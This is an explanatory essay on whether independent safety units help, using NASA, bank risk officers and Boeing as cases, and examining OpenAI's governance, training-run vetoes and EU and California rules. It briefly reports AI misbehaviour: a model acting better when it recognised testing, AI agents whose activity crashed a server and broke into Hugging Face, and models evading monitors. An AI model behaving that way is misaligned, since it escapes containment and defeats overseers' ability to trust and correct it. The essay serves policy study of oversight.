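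NASA's separate reporting line for safety didn't prevent poor decisions about Starliner, a Boeing spacecraft that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. NASA brought the spacecraft home empty, and the astronauts returned months later on another one. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, who said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and put the crew at risk. He also said NASA had left so much of the work to Boeing that it lacked the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence. A separate reporting line can't make up for that missing knowledge. But NASA's checks hadn't failed completely, since it did decide against bringing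 the crew home in Starliner.

The NASA case is detailed, but it is weak evidence of cause and effect. Investigators studied the agency after disasters, when they already knew which warnings mattered. They had no comparable list of launches that safety staff had stopped or made safer. Vaughan also worked for the Columbia board, so her agreement with its conclusions does not independently confirm them.

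### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

Banks allow a more systematic comparison because there are many of them and they all went through the same crisis. Many large banks have a chief risk officer, who watches for losses that could threaten the whole company. Some of these officers report to the chief executive, who may want to expand a profitable but risky business, and others report directly to the board.

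Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared the performance of American banks during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, measured by shareholder returns and by profits relative to shareholders' capital. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board, rather than to the chief executive or somebody else, did significantly better on both measures, which mostly meant they had smaller losses. The usual signs of good corporate governance, such as an independent board, did not predict better results and sometimes predicted worse ones.

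Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 of the largest listed American banking groups. The index measured the chief risk officer's status more than whom the officer reported to. It covered whether the group had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the person's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent members had banking experience.

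One of the main outcomes they measured was tail risk, the average fall in a group's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Groups with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans and better returns. An earlier version of the paper also reported that these groups held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities.

Careful banks may simply be more likely to appoint strong risk officers. Suppose that risk officers make no difference, and that half of all banks are careful and lose 10 per cent of their value in a crisis, while the other half are reckless and lose 30 per cent. If 80 per cent of the careful banks and 20 per cent of the reckless ones have a strong risk officer, banks with one will lose 14 per cent on average and banks without one will lose 26 per cent, so the risk officers will appear to have saved 12 per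 cent of the banks' value.

Ellul and Yerramilli pointed out that the bias could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to hire a strong risk officer. They followed banking groups from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher index in one year was followed by lower tail risk in the next. This makes permanent differences between banks less likely to explain the whole pattern, but a new chief executive who wanted a safer bank might still strengthen risk management and sell risky assets around the same time.

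Both studies measured losses, so they are more informative about restraint than about research. A bank may have avoided mortgage securities because its risk officer discovered a flaw in how everybody valued them. Or the officer may have noticed only that the bank was exceeding an ordinary limit, and had enough standing to make the traders stop.

### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed the software to rely on one sensor at a time.

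Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint some of their own engineers to act on its behalf. These engineers once reported directly to the FAA, but for the MAX they reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The US House transportation committee cited these figures in its 2020 report on the crashes and concluded that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. An international team of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure on the engineers who worked on MCAS.

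That is good evidence that the reporting line made it harder to object, but it is less clear that a different reporting line would have changed what engineers studied. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would react within about four seconds, and did not give the FAA the test result. Somebody had found the danger in this case, and the failure came afterwards. But the international team also found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as one complete system in its certification documents. Separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about it, much as different offices at NASA had each seen part of the foam problem.

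Before the crashes, most Boeing engineers reported mainly to the business managers of the aircraft they worked on. In September 2019, the company announced that they would all report to its chief engineer, and it created a central safety organisation under him. Boeing also changed how it managed the engineers who acted for the FAA. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under a law passed after the crashes found that this second change gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still punish an engineer through pay or rankings for temporary layoffs. The panel also found that many employees did not understand the company's new safety procedures.

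A month before the panel reported, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts after a repair. The accident shows how a company can correct the management fault behind its last disaster and remain exposed to a different one. The new reporting line for engineers was not meant to prevent factory mistakes, so the accident isn't evidence that it failed.

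### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of the people in these cases were checking a known type of hazard against an existing standard. An O-ring was not supposed to erode, foam was not supposed to fall off the tank, and a bank could limit how many mortgage securities it held. A safety officer who found a breach might lose the argument but could at least point to the rule. No such standard exists for aligning an AI system much more capable than people. Even if an AI company gave an independent unit sole power over technical requirements, as the Columbia board recommended for NASA, the unit would still have to work out what those requirements should be.

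An independent safety unit at an AI company would also have to invent the tests. Unlike a wing panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised that Anthropic was testing it. A fully independent inspector who applied those tests correctly would have passed the model. Catching the problem took technical skill and close access to the model's internals.

The comparison with other industries is weakest for the choice between near-term mitigation and long-term alignment research. NASA's safety staff worked on a vehicle that was already flying, risk officers assessed loans and investments their banks held or were about to buy, and Boeing's engineers worked on an aircraft the company wanted to sell. Nobody measured whether independence led them to spend more time on dangers that might appear ten years later. An independent unit at an AI company could become very good at blocking unsafe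 releases and still do no long-term research. The patent studies of central and divisional laboratories, despite their flaws, are more relevant to this choice because they examine what researchers choose to study.

Checking and inventing can overlap, though. NASA treated the shuttle as a routine vehicle when it was still experimental. Its engineers did not fully understand why the foam came off or what it could do to a wing, and finding out would have required research. Dangerous-capability evaluations are becoming more like conventional inspection, as companies set thresholds in advance and test each new model against them. The experience of NASA and the banks is therefore more useful for deciding who should run those tests than where to put alignment researchers.

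NASA's experience also suggests that an independent AI safety unit would need its own computing power and early access to models, just as shuttle safety staff needed money and laboratories. These would let it check other people's claims and follow up results that a product team had dismissed. But the Columbia board could settle an argument by firing foam at a real wing panel. Alignment researchers can't yet run an equivalent test on a superhuman system, so they have to use substitutes, such as the small model that stood in for human supervisors in OpenAI's 2023 experiments.

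## What do board committees and laws add?

After the Columbia disaster, investigators wanted people outside the shuttle programme to control its technical requirements. AI companies have mostly kept their safety teams inside the divisions that build the models. But OpenAI has put a committee of directors above its managers, and Europe and California have introduced rules on how the largest developers govern severe risks. Such committees and rules could give an embedded safety team some of the protection of an independent reporting line, and could also change what the team spends its time on.

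### A committee above the managers

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on the committee, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, became its chair. The board said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

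In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, has examined how well OpenAI is keeping to them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the Foundation's board and can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can observe the company's board meetings but is not one of its directors. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its shareholders' profits.

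In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman about how the committee had used its power. He said there were two times "where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for an answer delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back. The campaigners welcomed this but noted that the public doesn't know when the committee used its powers or why.

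The requests for information probably affect a safety team's projects more than the two formal delays do. If the directors ask whether a model could plan a cyberattack, someone at OpenAI has to find out before the launch. A committee that does most of its work at the final review will therefore create demand for tests of nearly finished models. It could also ask how OpenAI plans to supervise the systems it will build in three years, but the delays Kolter described all applied to particular models.

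Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that when directors know less than the staff, it is sensible for them to refuse to approve an AI model until the evidence arrives. But the directors also need to know there is something to ask about. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Staff made these decisions within days, during research, when no release was waiting for the committee's approval. According to Not For Private Gain, it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the company's earlier failures to contain its models.

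The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The executives replied that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. Part-time directors won't hear a warning that stops with executives unless someone has another way to send it to them.

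The directors also seem to have little help overseeing the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support this work. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". The directors can stop a release, but they presumably get most of their facts from the company that wants to go ahead with it, which puts them in much the same position as Shuttle safety staff were in.

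In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee, and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment gives the committee a member who can judge alignment research for himself, since he led that research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on training models with human feedback. It also seems to meet a requirement from the attorneys general that, by late October, the Foundation have a second director who serves only on its board.

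Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, but said these numbers were his own beliefs and not the output of a model. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it met the challenge.

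His arrival should give the committee more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because he can ask why OpenAI expects a training method to keep working in much stronger models and will recognise a poor answer. But the committee's known powers concern safeguards and releases, including blocking a model's release. There is no public sign that it can hire alignment researchers or give them a larger share of the computing cluster.

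### Who can stop a training run?

OpenAI's procedures now also apply well before release. 日本時事新聞 reports that under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage of a model's development, and the board committee oversees them. In the safety review before staff use a model in their daily work, testers replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, they review the warnings that monitoring software raised during staff use.

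A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to be willing to give that order. The system acts on the machinery that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Under the guidelines, once a safety case for a training run is ready, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then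 review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert by its deadline, the run stops automatically.

The guidelines also make the leaders of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and these responsibilities count in their performance reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests this could matter a good deal, because it changes the rewards for the people who train the models as well as for the safety team.

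But all these vetoes belong to managers. Since the merger of July 2026, the head of safety has reported to a vice-president who runs both research and safety, so two of the vetoes may belong to a boss and her subordinate. It takes more courage to veto a run when your own boss wants it. The committee can at least read the safety cases, and auditors should get enough access to check them. That would let the directors see what happens during training, where the trouble of June and July began.

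OpenAI has shown that it can stop its most important work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August 2026. In September, OpenAI suspended training of its strongest models. Neither case shows whether the directors could impose a pause on unwilling executives.

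### Owners, overseers and auditors

The three lines model, which Jonas Schuett adapted for AI companies, can add independence without moving the safety team. Managers are responsible for the risks their work creates, overseers such as risk managers and lawyers question their decisions, and auditors check both groups and report to the board. Schuett expected this structure to reveal risks that nobody was managing.

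The break-in at Hugging Face shows how the three-lines model might work. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. Under the three-lines model, the research lead who ran the evaluations would have been responsible for switching the monitors on. A risk officer outside the research division would have kept a list of current evaluations and asked why these had no monitor. An auditor would have compared a sample of past evaluations with the officer's list and told the board if the two didn't match. Neither the officer nor the auditor would have needed to know much about alignment.

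This division of labour should, in theory, help long-term research, because alignment researchers can stay close to the models and get on with their experiments while other people do the checking. But few people understand a new model well enough to question its developers, and those people may be the alignment researchers themselves. If a company makes them its overseers, it gets better oversight but loses some of their research.

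The three-lines model also has a mixed record. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had not prevented failures at banks, partly because the boundaries between the lines were blurred. The staff who brought in revenue also had higher status than those who checked them. An AI company could repeat that problem by appointing a risk officer whom no researcher takes seriously.

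### What Europe and California require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety framework comes from the voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, although Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes the framework as mandatory under the Act.

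Measure 8.1 of the code's safety and security chapter divides responsibility into four parts that closely resemble the three lines plus a board. The table's last column lists the nearest equivalents at OpenAI.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it under the code | Nearest equivalent at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products | The leaders of each training run |
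| Supporting and monitoring that work | A senior executive who does not run research or product development | Legal and compliance staff, perhaps; the vice-president in charge of safety is also responsible for research |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The Safety and Security Committee and, for EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Assurance (checking that the arrangements work) | An internal auditor or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Outside assessors, and auditors with access to the safety cases |

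A company that divides responsibility this way can presume that it meets the measure, though other arrangements might also be acceptable. OpenAI's merger of research and safety therefore doesn't automatically break the code, but the company would lose the presumption if it relied on its vice-president of research and safety to do the monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't show whether it does, because it assigns responsibility for compliance to two of the group's companies and not to a particular executive.

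Measure 8.3 concerns the culture around the safety staff, which includes giving risk assessors enough independence to work without bias and not retaliating against people who report concerns to the authorities. An embedded team could meet this standard, provided its managers don't punish unwelcome findings.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is less specific about who should do what. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer's internal governance will ensure that staff carry out the promised processes. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is not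 much for companies of this size.

The law may do more for an embedded team through section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must generally share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee whose emails executives had ignored would have another way to reach the board, whatever division she worked in.

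### Do these duties pull staff towards tests and documents?

Because legal duties come with deadlines and long-term alignment research usually doesn't, an understaffed safety team might finish its required reports and postpone its research, even if nobody intended that. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this result.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much regular work such duties involve. For each model the framework covers, the company reports on its risk assessment and explains in writing why it accepts the remaining risk. It decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and reassesses the framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it publishes the reasons within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) described the framework as a document about "specific regulatory obligations", while its older Preparedness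 Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Outside reviewers can add to the pressure on safety teams to write documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from how they identify risks to how they govern them. Such grades help the public compare companies' promises, but a company could raise its grade by writing a better framework, without starting any new research projects.

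But some of the framework's tests don't exist yet. OpenAI calls most of its risk levels for loss of control "exploratory", except those for AI that improves itself. It also says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. Before anyone can routinely test models for hidden intentions, researchers have to discover how to detect them.

There is some evidence from hiring. In December 2025, OpenAI sought a head of preparedness to work largely on evaluations. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped lead its work on safety cases. Safety cases evidently need experienced people who could be doing other work. But Google was still recruiting engineers for its long-term alignment team in August 2026, and a few posts can't show whether the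 balance of hiring has changed since the new rules arrived.

The dismissed researchers' account doesn't fit the complaint about paperwork. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work at the company. Korbak had joined to study whether people can monitor models through their written reasoning, and later became METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni studied how misalignment arises, and also took part in the investigation. Because of the accident itself, both spent time on the investigation that they might have spent on research. But Korbak and colleagues counted the investigation and the work with outside auditors "among our proudest achievements".

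They objected to unclear rules, not to having too many. They wrote that internal policies for the investigation were still developing while they worked on it, and they asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A written procedure can make a project possible for researchers who depend on outside contacts. The case of the two employees whom executives ignored also doesn't support the idea that regulators are the main source of time pressure, because the pressure to test quickly came from release dates.

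These duties create a lot of testing and writing, but there is no good evidence yet that they have displaced research. The effect on research depends largely on whether a company hires people to do the extra work. Suppose Halden AI has six safety staff on long-term research and four on evaluations, and new rules create work for two more people. Unless the company hires two people, two researchers will probably have to move to the new work, which would cut the research by a third even if the team's manager stays the same. The European code directs companies to provide enough resources for managing severe risks, but doesn't specify an amount.

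### Work that a product manager would cut

Legal duties can also protect work that no customer asks for. A model that evades monitoring inside its developer's own lab will rarely cause a user to complain, so a product manager has little reason to fund research on it. California now requires the largest developers to say how they manage this risk and to do what they said. A safety researcher can cite that commitment when her manager wants to drop the project. Ethics staff at technology companies found that legal risk was one of the few arguments that reliably persuaded product teams.

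Some duties require research directly. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, researchers who investigate a serious case of misalignment should look for its cause in the model's training. They might, for example, retrain the model without one part of the training to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. The company also commits to publishing the findings. Such a study is an urgent response to an incident, but learning how unwanted goals develop could also help researchers align much stronger models. When one project serves both purposes, a duty to investigate doesn't have to displace long-term work.

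A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. *Not For Private Gain* argues that this has happened at OpenAI. The *Preparedness Framework* includes a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level until suitable safeguards are ready, and it covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which carries legal penalties in California, leaves out the commitment to stop development and mostly covers models released to the public. It also says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI responds that the two documents work together and that the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond the law. Even so, a manager who has to cut work will find it easier to cut what appears only in the voluntary document.

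Neither the European code nor the Californian law requires a company to study how people could supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI's committee might be able to impose that requirement, if its right to approve decisions about safety and security extends to training. It could refuse to let a training run continue until the company explains why its alignment methods should still work on the resulting model. The launch would then have to wait for an answer to a long-term research question, so even a manager who cared only about the launch would want people working on it.
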